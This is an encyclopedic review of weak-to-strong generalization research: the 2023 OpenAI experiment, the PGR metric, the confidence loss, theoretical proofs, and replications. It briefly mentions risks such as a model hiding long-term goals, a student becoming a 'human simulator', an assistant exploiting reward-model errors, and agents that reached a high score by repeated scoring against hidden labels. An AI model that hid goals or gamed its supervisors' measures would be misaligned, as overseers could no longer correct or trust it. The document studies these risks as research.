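# Weak-to-strong generalization: critiques, theory and replications

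## The original experiment and its analogy

Weak-to-strong generalization is an effect in machine learning in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and measured it across language models of very different sizes. They worked at OpenAI and were interested in how people could supervise future AI systems whose work they can't judge. In their experiment, the weak model stands in for the human supervisor, and researchers have argued since then about how good a stand-in it is.

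Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples that serve one purpose. Each example usually comes with a label, the answer the model should learn to give, such as "positive" for a favourable film review. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to turn a pretrained language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of responses, and developers use their choices as labels to fine-tune a reward model, which predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. The developers then adjust the assistant until its responses score well with the reward model.

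All of this depends on people being able to tell a good response from a bad one. For a few lines of code they usually can. Burns and colleagues consider an assistant that produces a million lines of extremely complicated code. Its users could not tell whether the code does what they asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that raters may also score a correct response very poorly if they do not understand it. Either way, the labels contain errors, and it is unclear how a model fine-tuned on them will behave on work that nobody could check.

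OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work on this problem. In the post announcing the team, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote that current alignment methods (methods for making a system follow human intent) would not scale to superintelligence, because they rely on people's ability to supervise. Researchers could not study the problem directly because there were no superhuman general-purpose models to experiment on. Earlier work had mostly either treated the problem in theory or studied people supervising existing models, which they could still judge fairly well. Burns and colleagues reproduced the gap between a weaker supervisor and a stronger model at a smaller scale, by having a small model supervise a large one. That experiment needs no human raters, runs quickly, and has correct answers to check against.

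### Three training runs

The experiment uses a task with known answers and two pretrained models, one small and one large. The researchers first fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, which made it the weak supervisor, and then had it predict the answers to examples outside its training set. Those predictions, including the wrong ones, are the weak labels. For the language tasks, they trained the supervisor on half of each dataset, had it label the other half, and kept its probabilities (such as 70% yes) instead of rounding them to yes or no.

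In the second run they fine-tuned the large model on the weak labels to produce the strong student. Nothing in this training indicates which labels are wrong. In the third run they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do the task under good supervision. Its performance is the strong ceiling.

The measure that ties the three runs together is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

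PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that reproduced its supervisor's answers, errors included, would score 0, and one that did as well as if it had been trained on correct labels would score 1.

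Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show the size of the gain. Accuracies of 88%, 89% and 90% also give 0.5, though the gain is only one point. Computing PGR also requires correct labels, which nobody would have in the situation the experiment represents. Burns (2023) presented the results in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk given days before the paper came out, and a listener raised a similar worry, asking how human supervisors would know that a model had generalized in the way they meant. Burns suspected that researchers could estimate this without labels, for instance by checking whether the training leaves room for several generalizations with very different predictions. If it does, they should not trust the one they got. He described most of that as future work.

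### Results on language, chess and human preferences

The models all came from the GPT-4 family and shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The family does not include the released GPT-2 or GPT-3, so phrases such as "GPT-2-level supervisor" refer to a model of comparable ability. The percentages below are these models' results from 2023, and newer systems have long since overtaken all of them.

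The first group of tasks consisted of 22 standard language datasets, covering topics such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, all converted into yes-or-no questions. Students beat their supervisors by a wide margin. Even with very weak supervisors and far larger students, Burns and colleagues recovered more than 20% of the gap, and for the largest students PGR was often above 50%. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. The increase with student size is encouraging because the worry is that students will keep growing while their human supervisors stay as they are.

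In chess, by contrast, PGR fell as the student grew, for any given supervisor. The models were fine-tuned on 50,000 puzzles from the website Lichess and had to give the best first move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but it could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. The pretraining data included chess games by fairly strong players, and in some cases a student with a much weaker supervisor solved fewer puzzles than the same pretrained model did without fine-tuning. PGR does not measure this decline because it compares the student with its supervisor, not with the model before fine-tuning.

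The third task was the closest to real alignment work. Burns and colleagues took the human comparisons that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models and tested how well a student trained on a weaker reward model's guesses could predict them. The student recovered roughly 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in compute. They measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not train an assistant against it, so the results don't show what would happen once an assistant learned to exploit the reward model's remaining mistakes.

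From these results they concluded that RLHF with ordinary human labels "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models unless something is added to it. The conference version, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), has the same numbers but softens this to "may scale poorly". The softer wording seems right for an inference from small models to people. The basic pattern was not limited to OpenAI's models. *Trust Functions* (2026) sums up several years of earlier experiments by saying that students could surpass their teachers but did not match students trained on correct labels.

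### The confidence loss

Plain fine-tuning on weak labels asks the student to imitate its supervisor, mistakes and all. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, it would do exactly that, and PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues therefore looked for ways to let the student disagree. Their most successful one, the confidence loss, changes the quantity that training tries to make small:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

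Here x is an example, f(x) is the probability of "yes" that the student gives it, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's probability, the weak label. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The first term is ordinary training on the weak label. In the second, the target f̂_t(x) is the student's own prediction, rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much this rounded prediction counts relative to the weak label.

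The same loss can be written with a single target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). Suppose the supervisor puts the chance of "yes" at 0.3, the student puts it at 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. In plain fine-tuning the target is 0.3, and training pushes the student towards "no". With α at 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident in it. The same would happen if the answer were wrong, so the method can only help where the student's own predictions are better than its supervisor's labels.

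The researchers raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, so that the student could learn the task from the weak labels before its own predictions carried much weight. They also reset the threshold for each batch of examples so that exactly half of the student's predictions counted as "yes". This relies on knowing that the datasets were balanced, and they describe it as practical only for classification with few possible answers. The balancing made little difference for most datasets but a considerable difference in a few cases.

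On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The size of the improvement depends on the supervisor, since the paper reports that GPT-4 recovers about half the gap under a GPT-2-level supervisor even without this loss. Burns said in his talk that a supervisor with about 60% accuracy yields a student with more than 80% accuracy. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), placed the resulting model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on these tasks.

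The gain depended on scale. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, and it helped little or did harm when supervisor and student were close in size. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, later tried the loss with an 8-billion-parameter student and a half-billion-parameter supervisor. The loss came out ahead on 16 of 21 datasets, a result too weak to establish an effect and roughly consistent with the original curves for models that small.

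### Other remedies

Bootstrapping through two intermediate models, rather than training the final student directly on the smallest model's labels, helped with chess. The smallest model supervised a somewhat larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on up to the final student. Accuracy kept rising with student size, where it had previously levelled off. In preliminary trials, the same procedure gave only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modeling.

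For reward modeling, Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including both good and bad responses but not the human preferences. They wanted to make the subject matter more prominent in the model before training it on the weak labels. PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training. They reached 30 to 40% by also stopping each run at its best point, but finding that point required the correct labels, so the result shows only what a better stopping rule might achieve.

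No method worked in every setting, and many standard techniques, including stronger regularization, rephrasing the inputs and averaging the model's weights over time, did little or nothing. Keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were very bad, around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70 to 80%.

Human-preference data remained difficult for years. For Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences, with small open models as supervisor and student, and reached a PGR of only 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem and nearly closed the gap within five days, with a PGR of 0.97. The agents could submit predictions without limit and receive a PGR score each time, so the correct labels guided their search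 even though the agents never saw them. This success has not yet produced a method that works across models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the project, that when they applied one of the leading methods to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise.

### Reasons for hope and conceded weaknesses

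Burns and colleagues had a reason to expect the strong model to do better than imitate its supervisor. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only has to elicit this knowledge, by getting the model to apply it to the task, rather than teach a new skill. Labels that are often wrong may be enough to indicate which task is meant. Whether pretrained models have such knowledge about the things that matter for safety is a separate dispute.

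If they do, developers could train a reward model or a safety classifier that judges work better than the people who supervised it, and use it to align the first system able to do alignment research itself. The paper states several assumptions behind this plan. The pretrained model must not already be pursuing long-term goals and hiding them. A concept such as honesty must come naturally enough to the model for weak labels to pick it out, and the elicited concept must survive whatever optimization pressure developers put on it. The gap between supervisor and student should also be moderate, perhaps four orders of magnitude of effective compute at most. The authors do not think these assumptions hold by default.

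The 2023 paper also concedes two weaknesses in its analogy. The first is imitation saliency. Future models may find human errors easy to predict, and therefore easy to copy, because they have learned from human text, whereas the students in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small models. The second is pretraining leakage. The students may have done well because their pretraining text already showed people performing these tasks at human level, which no text could do for superhuman abilities. Both weaknesses would make the experiment's scores too optimistic as a forecast of how well human supervision will work.

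## Proofs that a student can outperform its supervisor

The 2023 experiments did not establish when a strong student is guaranteed to outperform its weak supervisor. Two 2024 papers proved that the student can avoid learning some of the supervisor's errors during training. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur) considers errors that the student cannot express, while *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan) considers errors that conflict with correct labels on similar examples.

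### The misfit theorem

Charikar and colleagues studied regression, the task of predicting a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. Their student has two parts. Pretraining supplies a representation, the internal features into which the model turns each input, and this part stays fixed. Fine-tuning only chooses a function on top of it, typically a weighted sum of the features. The error of a model is the average squared difference between its predictions and the true answers. The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and its supervisor's, so it measures how far the two still disagree after training. The theorem is:

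student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 8 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 4.

The theorem requires three assumptions besides the squared loss. First, the functions available to the student must form a convex set, meaning a weighted average of any two of them is also available. The set of all weighted sums of some fixed features is convex, for example. Second, training must find the available function closest to the supervisor over all possible inputs, which would take unlimited weak labels. Third, the set must contain a function that computes every correct answer from the student's representation. The theorem assumes nothing about the supervisor or its errors.

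The proof is geometric. Treat every function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their predictions. Let T be the truth, W the weak supervisor and S the trained student. Training places S at the point of the student's set nearest to W, which mathematicians call the projection of W onto the set. Expanding the squared distance from W to T gives:

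|W − T|² = |W − S|² + |S − T|² + 2(W − S)·(S − T)

The left side is the supervisor's error, and the first two terms on the right are the misfit and the student's error. The theorem follows if the last term is not negative. A tiny step from S towards T stays inside the set, because the set is convex and contains both points. The step cannot bring the student closer to W, because S is already the nearest point in the set to W. The lines from S to W and from S to T must therefore meet at 90 degrees or more, which makes the last term zero or positive. When the set contains all weighted sums of the features, it is flat, so the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit.

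A case with only two inputs shows the effect of the assumptions. Each function is a pair of predictions, or a point in the plane. Suppose the student can predict any number for the first input but must predict 0 for the second, so it can only reach points on the horizontal axis. The table uses total squared differences to keep the numbers whole.

| Truth | Supervisor | Student | Supervisor error | Misfit | Student error |
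|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (3, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 8 |

In the first row, the supervisor is off by 2 on both inputs. The student copies the mistake on the first input but not the one on the second, which it can't express. In the second row, the supervisor's only mistake lies on the axis, so the student reproduces it exactly, and there is no misfit and no gain. In the last row, the supervisor is right about the second input, but the student can't express that answer. The misfit is 4, as in the first row, but here it is the error that the student adds, which leaves it with twice its supervisor's error.

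Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for a truth that lies slightly outside the student's set and for a finite number of weak labels. This version adds error terms that shrink as the truth gets closer to the set and as the number of labels grows. The guarantee is therefore only useful when the student's representation is good enough for the task. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) and other work examine whether pretraining supplies such a representation.

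### Tests on synthetic and molecular data

Charikar and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial tasks, with a random five-layer network defining the true features. They pretrained a two-layer network as the supervisor and an eight-layer network as the student, using ten tasks with 2,000 examples each. They then applied the usual weak-to-strong procedure to 100 new tasks. The student's gain was almost exactly the misfit. Since the students used weighted sums of features, the geometry requires this match when they can represent the true function. The match also held when the students had to learn their own imperfect features and when the researchers added a nonlinear step that made the set of functions non-convex, and these results are more informative.

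Charikar and colleagues also ran a test on real data, using MolBERT, a 12-layer model pretrained on molecules, as the student's representation. The supervisors were much smaller models with little pretraining, and the tasks were to predict properties such as solubility on three datasets. Larger misfit again went with larger gains, but the predicted limit on the student's error, supervisor error minus misfit, did not always hold. All eight students exceeded it on the Lipop dataset, where the best student had an error of 1.07 against a limit of 0.90. On another dataset, ESOL, four of the eight limits were negative, which is impossible for a squared error. Charikar and colleagues conclude that the extra error terms in the guarantee were not negligible.

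They also used the limits to choose among students, picking the one with the lowest limit. This found the best student on Lipop and ESOL, but on the third dataset, FreeSolv, it picked one with an error of 5.00 when the best had 3.84. The method requires the supervisor's true error, so it can't be used without correct labels.

When the researchers reversed the roles, so that the eight-layer network supervised the two-layer one, the student got worse by about the amount of the misfit. The same thing happened with the original roles once they cut the pretraining data to five tasks with 250 examples each. With so little data, the smaller network learned better features than the larger one, and the larger network lost accuracy by training on the smaller one's labels. In this theory, a student's strength therefore depends on the quality of its representation, and a larger network has an advantage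 only if pretraining gives it better features.

### Neighbouring examples and film reviews

The misfit theorem treats the supervisor's errors as a distance and ignores how they are spread over the data. Lang and colleagues studied classification, where the spread matters. Their supervisor can be a model or a crude rule, and it may abstain on some inputs. They distinguish two ways a student can improve on it. In pseudolabel correction, the student is more accurate than the weak labels on the examples that have them. In coverage expansion, it does well on examples where the supervisor abstained.

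Their running example is a rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if it occurs less often, and otherwise abstains. The rule wrongly gives a positive label to a review that calls a film "an incredible burden", but correctly gives a negative label to the same review with "a horrible burden" instead. A student that treats the two versions alike cannot match both labels. If correct labels are more common among similar reviews, the student fits the data better by labeling both versions negative.

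The proof makes this precise using neighbourhoods, robustness and expansion. The neighbourhood of an example is a set of similar examples, here paraphrases of a review. A student is robust at an example if it gives the example and its neighbours the same answer. Expansion describes how well the neighbourhoods connect correctly labelled examples to wrongly labelled ones. It applies to any large enough group of correctly labelled reviews that a robust student classifies correctly. If expansion is c, the share of wrongly labelled reviews that neighbour the group is more than c times the group's share of the correctly labelled ones. With c at 0.85, a group containing half of the correctly labelled reviews would neighbour more than 42% of the wrongly labelled ones. Because the student is robust, it classifies those neighbours correctly too.

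For examples of one true class, with a supervisor that mislabels a share α of them, the correction bound is:

student error ≤ [2α / (1 − 2α)] · (share of non-robust examples) + disagreement + α(1 − 1.5c)

Disagreement is the share of weak labels that the student does not match. The bound applies when α is below one half and the student fits the weak labels reasonably well. Without information about neighbourhoods, the only guarantee would be that the student's error is at most disagreement plus α, which never ensures an improvement. Expansion shrinks the α term and makes it negative once c exceeds two thirds. For a perfectly robust student, the bound guarantees an improvement whenever disagreement is below 1.5cα.

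Lang and colleagues applied the rule to IMDb film reviews, and it labelled only 6% of them. A student that used only word counts learned the rule itself. It had exactly the rule's accuracy on the labelled reviews and classified all the others as negative, for an overall accuracy of 50.1%. The same kind of classifier reached 84.9% with correct labels, so the student did not lack capacity. A simple classifier built on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns sentences into features reflecting their meaning, averaged 81.8% after training on the same weak labels and reached 89.4% with correct ones.

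The researchers also measured expansion, using a paraphrasing model and GPT-4 to rewrite reviews so that the rule would change its answer. On the reviews that the rule had labelled, the SentenceBERT student gave these results:

| True class | Rule's error | Expansion | Disagreement | Computed bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

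The bounds correctly separated the class on which the student improved from the one on which it did not. They come from a tighter version of the formula above, since the formula itself would give 0.09 and 0.37. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs. Its average error on positive reviews was 0.31, slightly lower than the rule's, but the runs varied too much for this to be a consistent gain.

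The experiment is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for the guarantee. Lang and colleagues left out the term for non-robust examples when they computed the bounds. They estimated the worst expansion from the five trained students because no practical method can find the group that has it. They also needed the true classes to measure the rule's error and sort the reviews, so a supervisor who did not know which labels were wrong could not do this calculation.

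### Classification without convexity

The misfit theorem did not cover the language tasks in the 2023 experiments, where models were trained on yes-or-no questions with cross-entropy loss. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it to that loss by replacing squared distance with a broader family of measures that obey a similar version of Pythagoras's theorem. They still needed convexity, which ordinary classifiers lack. Averaging the probabilities from two classifiers generally gives predictions that no single classifier of the same kind can make, so they trained a mixture of many classifiers at once. They also had to swap the student and supervisor in the training loss, so the result does not describe the standard procedure.

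Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, dropped both convexity and the requirement that the student can express the truth. Their inequality has the same form as before, with one addition:

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit + ε

The errors here are averages over many possible training runs. The residual ε depends on the product of two distances, the student's distance from the truth and its distance from an averaged supervisor. Different training data would have produced different supervisors, and the averaged supervisor is the mean of those that could have led to the same student. If the student matches this average, ε is zero and the student must do better than a typical individual supervisor, for the same reason that averaging several people's guesses usually reduces the error.

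Xu and colleagues proved that the misfit stays above zero while ε vanishes in one form of linear regression, where the student is far larger than its supervisor and has fewer weak labels than the input has dimensions. The student's gain over its supervisor approaches B(1 − γ), where B is the variance of the supervisors' weights and γ is the number of weak labels divided by the number of dimensions. This gain comes entirely from differences among the possible supervisors. Averaging does not remove a mistake that all of them make, which is a serious limitation if human supervisors tend to make the same mistakes.

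For cross-entropy, they prove the inequality but not that ε becomes small. The inequality favours students that make confident predictions, which fits the success of the confidence loss in 2023. It also led them to combine ordinary cross-entropy with its reversed form. The better of two such combinations beat ordinary cross-entropy in all 12 pairings of dataset and models, by 0.05 to 3.2 percentage points.

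### The number of weak labels

In the plane example, a student that could express its supervisor's mistake copied it and gained nothing. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, proved that such a student can still succeed if it has a limited number of weak labels. Their models are linear classifiers with more features than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit every label exactly, and training picks the one with the smallest weights. This favours the features that the representation emphasizes, and the student's representation puts more emphasis than the supervisor's on the feature that determines the true answer.

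The supervisor in their model is extremely weak. As the problem grows, its accuracy falls towards 50%, no better than a coin toss. Each of its labels still carries a slight trace of the truth, and the student's accuracy depends on how much of this survives training:

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(λ)/π

Here λ is the ratio of true signal to noise in the student's predictions. A ratio of 1 gives 75% accuracy. Wu and Sahai proved that above a threshold number of weak labels, λ grows without limit and the student approaches perfect accuracy. Below the threshold, λ shrinks to zero and the student ends up guessing at random, as its supervisor does. The jump is sharp only for infinitely large problems. In their simulations, with a supervisor trained on 50 examples, accuracy rose gradually as they added weak labels.

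The theorem also sets an upper limit on the number of labels. Wu and Sahai expect, but did not prove, that with enough labels the student learns to imitate its supervisor. Zeinalpour and Najafi later proved a result of this kind for linear regression in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). Their student and supervisor have the same features and training rule, so the student has no advantage. It can still outperform the supervisor when the number of weak labels falls in the right range. With too few labels it learns too little of the truth, and with too many it can reconstruct its supervisor's noise. The range depends on the noise and on how the data vary, and in some settings it includes every number of labels below the number of parameters. This makes the result hard to turn into a rule for real models, but it shows that collecting more weak labels can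 remove the gain.

### Predicting the gain without true labels

Misfit is appealing as a forecast of the student's gain because measuring it requires only the student's and supervisor's predictions, but it doesn't show whether their disagreements make the student more or less accurate. On yes-or-no questions, every disagreement either corrects a supervisor's mistake or introduces a new one. The student's gain is the number of corrections minus the number of new mistakes, whereas disagreement is their sum. If a supervisor is 60% accurate and its student disagrees with it on 20% of the questions, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

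The film reviews are a real example of this. The student disagreed with the rule far more often on positive reviews than on negative ones (0.29 against 0.12), but it clearly improved only on the negative ones. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved that the student's error can differ from its supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement, in either direction. A student that hardly disagrees with its supervisor therefore cannot be much better, while one that disagrees a lot might be much better or much worse.

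The misfit theorem removes the ambiguity by assuming that the student can express the truth. Charikar and colleagues point out that under this assumption any misfit is "in the correct direction". But nobody can confirm the assumption from weak labels alone, and the last row of the plane example shows what happens when it fails. Xu and colleagues avoid the assumption, but their ε depends on the true answers. Both results are better at explaining gains that researchers have already measured than at predicting gains on tasks without an answer key.

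*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives a different measure from the two models' representations. It scores how much of what the supervisor's features fail to capture can be represented by the student's features, since those are the errors the student could pick up. The score needs no labels and correlated strongly with the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter student across 28 smaller supervisors, which makes it promising for choosing a supervisor. However, the theory behind it bounds the student's distance from its strong ceiling, so it doesn't guarantee that the ceiling is high.

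The direct remedy is to obtain correct labels for a few of the cases where the student and supervisor disagree. On yes-or-no questions, the student is better than its supervisor exactly when it is right in more than half of those cases, and a random sample of them is enough to estimate that fraction. This would work for many tasks today, but it fails when no one can tell which answer is right, as with the million lines of code that Burns and colleagues had in mind.

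## Replications and tests of copied errors

The proofs do not resolve the objection that a student able to represent its supervisor's mistakes should end up copying them once it has seen enough weak labels. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu raised this worry about human supervisors in theoretical work on getting AI systems to report what they know. As Burns and colleagues summarize it, a superhuman model trained on human judgements could become a "human simulator", giving the answer a person would give instead of its own best prediction.

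*Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, puts the objection in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian learner assigns each hypothesis a probability and shifts probability towards those that predict the data best. Suppose a supervisor is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and the student considers two hypotheses. Under the first, the labels are the correct answers with 20% random errors. The second is an exact copy of the supervisor and predicts every label, including the wrong ones. Ten labels, two of them wrong, favour the copy by a factor of about 150. Even if the student initially considered the copy a million times less likely, about 28 labels would make the two hypotheses equally likely, and fine-tuning datasets usually contain thousands.

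The post argues that a real student may lack the hypothesis that copies the supervisor, even if the student is the more capable model. For example, a weak model might be undecided between the theory that a coin always lands heads and the theory that it always lands tails. If it picks one of the theories at random for each label, the labels look like tosses of a fair coin. A strong model that contains both theories need not contain the theory of a fair coin, so it may be unable to reproduce the mixture. A reader replied that such a supervisor would produce all heads or all tails, never a mixed sequence, so the student doesn't need a fair-coin theory. That is right for a single long sequence, but the labels are mixed when the supervisor labels many examples separately, which is closer to how weak-to-strong training works.

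The author still expects the strong model to copy the weak model's errors once the gap between them is large enough. The author proposes treating each label as limited evidence, which might double the odds of a hypothesis without ruling out its rivals. Repeated doubling would only delay the copying, so the weight of each further label would have to shrink fast enough to keep the total finite. The author describes the formal details as rushed, and the post includes no test of the idea.

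### Copying in the original experiment

If a student gradually learns to copy its supervisor's errors, its accuracy should rise early in training and then fall. Burns and colleagues saw this in reward modeling when the student was much larger than its supervisor. Accuracy often began to drop well before the student had gone through the data once. Memorizing repeated examples can't explain a drop that early, so the student was probably learning a pattern in the supervisor's errors that carried over to new examples. When the student and supervisor were close in size, accuracy usually kept rising.

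Stopping each run at its most accurate point, before the student overfit to the weak labels, raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modeling and 15 on language tasks. A real supervisor, without correct labels, could only stop where the student best matched held-out weak labels, which gave about a third of the benefit on language tasks. The confidence loss reduced the overfitting. On language tasks with a large gap between supervisor and student, stopping by the correct labels beat stopping by the weak ones by 15 points under plain fine-tuning, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss.

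Burns and colleagues also measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. If a supervisor is 70% accurate, a student that is always right will agree with it on exactly 70% of questions. If they agree on 80%, they must share a mistake on at least 10%. Under plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy on all three kinds of task, so the students were copying some errors. The confidence loss lowered agreement mainly on the supervisor's mistakes. In a handful of cases, students matched the correct answers more often than they matched the supervisor whose labels they had trained on.

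Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy. This trend counts against the simplest form of the objection, that a more capable student is always a better mimic. Zeinalpour and Najafi note that early stopping is one of the usual theoretical explanations for why students do not simply imitate, but Burns and colleagues did not stop these runs early. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models struggle to fit the errors of smaller models, at least with the limited data of fine-tuning.

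### Errors that are easy to imitate

The trend may not carry over to human supervisors, because a model pretrained on human text may find human errors much easier to copy (imitation saliency). According to the LessWrong post, copying could also become easier between models if the student's pretraining data contained a lot of text from its supervisor.

Burns and colleagues tested this by building supervisors whose errors were easy or hard to predict. They took the features that a mid-sized model computed for a set of science questions and trained simple classifiers on the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 of them to serve as supervisors. Their accuracy ranged from 58% to 85%. The student was the same kind of classifier but had access to every feature, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly, and it hardly improved on them.

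The researchers then made labels with the same accuracies by flipping correct answers at random. These errors had no pattern to learn, and the students became substantially more accurate than their labels. They also added random flips to the labels of the 300-feature supervisor. The student filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, and ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips.

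In the most extreme test, which used language models, every prompt ended with a sentence stating whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct, so the student could copy that judgment without having to predict it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This is a worst case, since a model supervised by people would normally have to predict their answers. But it shows that the large gains of 2023 depended on errors that were hard to imitate, and that the confidence loss helps little when errors are easy to imitate. Nobody knows how easily a superhuman model could imitate human errors.

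### Replications with open models

EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with open-weight models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets, most of them from the original paper. On four datasets, the supervisor, student and ceiling model were all almost perfect, which left no gap to recover. The student beat its supervisor on all the other 21. EleutherAI used weak labels on held-out examples to decide when to stop training, so this gain did not depend on access to correct answers.

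EleutherAI had much less success increasing the gain. The researchers had a trained student relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeated this once, but performance did not improve consistently. They also fitted simple classifiers to Llama's internal activations. Using these to replace the weak labels, or to remove the 10% that looked most suspect, generally gave worse results than ordinary training. The confidence loss led on 16 of the 21 datasets, but this could be chance, since two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

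*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) also reported mixed results for the confidence loss. When GPT-2 supervised four Qwen and Llama students, the loss gave a PGR 0.15 to 1.6 points lower than plain training. With four pairs of image models, the PGR was 0.15 to 8 points higher. Burns and colleagues reported their large improvement with students far bigger than any of these, so the later results do not refute it, but they do show that the loss does not help in every setting.

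EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. Several remedies failed, but that is only weak evidence for this view, since a better method might still exist.

*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) tested the method on tasks closer to the purpose of alignment. For safety, a small GPT-2 model supervised a medium-sized one in recognizing unsafe prompts. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling model 0.863, for a PGR of 0.18. Combining several supervisors' votes raised the student's score to 0.754, but it also raised the supervisors' score, and PGR fell to 0.17. In one example, supervisor and student both failed to recognize an unsafe prompt and responded to it.

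For toxicity, the models continued a piece of text and an automatic scorer rated the result, with lower scores being better. The supervisor averaged 0.259, the student 0.222 and the ceiling model 0.200. Ye and colleagues report a PGR of 0.373, but that is the share of the gap that remained open. The PGR calculated from these scores is 0.63. The student also outperformed its supervisor on questions about privacy policies. All of these models were tiny even by 2024 standards. The researchers had ChatGPT write safe prompts to add to existing sets of unsafe ones, so the safety classifiers may partly have learned to recognize ChatGPT's style.

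### Errors that models share

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether a student gains less when it already makes the same mistakes as its supervisor. They needed a measure of similarity that accounts for accuracy, because two good models agree often simply by both being right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

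Expected agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated. Two models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top answers.

The researchers paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 of the original language tasks with the confidence loss. Students gained most on tasks where they had been least similar to their supervisors before training (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy, since it shrank to −0.35 (modest but still statistically significant) once the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student. They could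 not test whether lower similarity causes larger gains, because they had no way to make two models less similar without changing their abilities.

The average accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

These averages imply a PGR of about 0.46. Goel and colleagues also found that the student correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong but the ceiling model got right. Each question had only two possible answers, so the student repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28%. This is the most direct count of copied errors in these experiments, and the student's training was meant to discourage copying.

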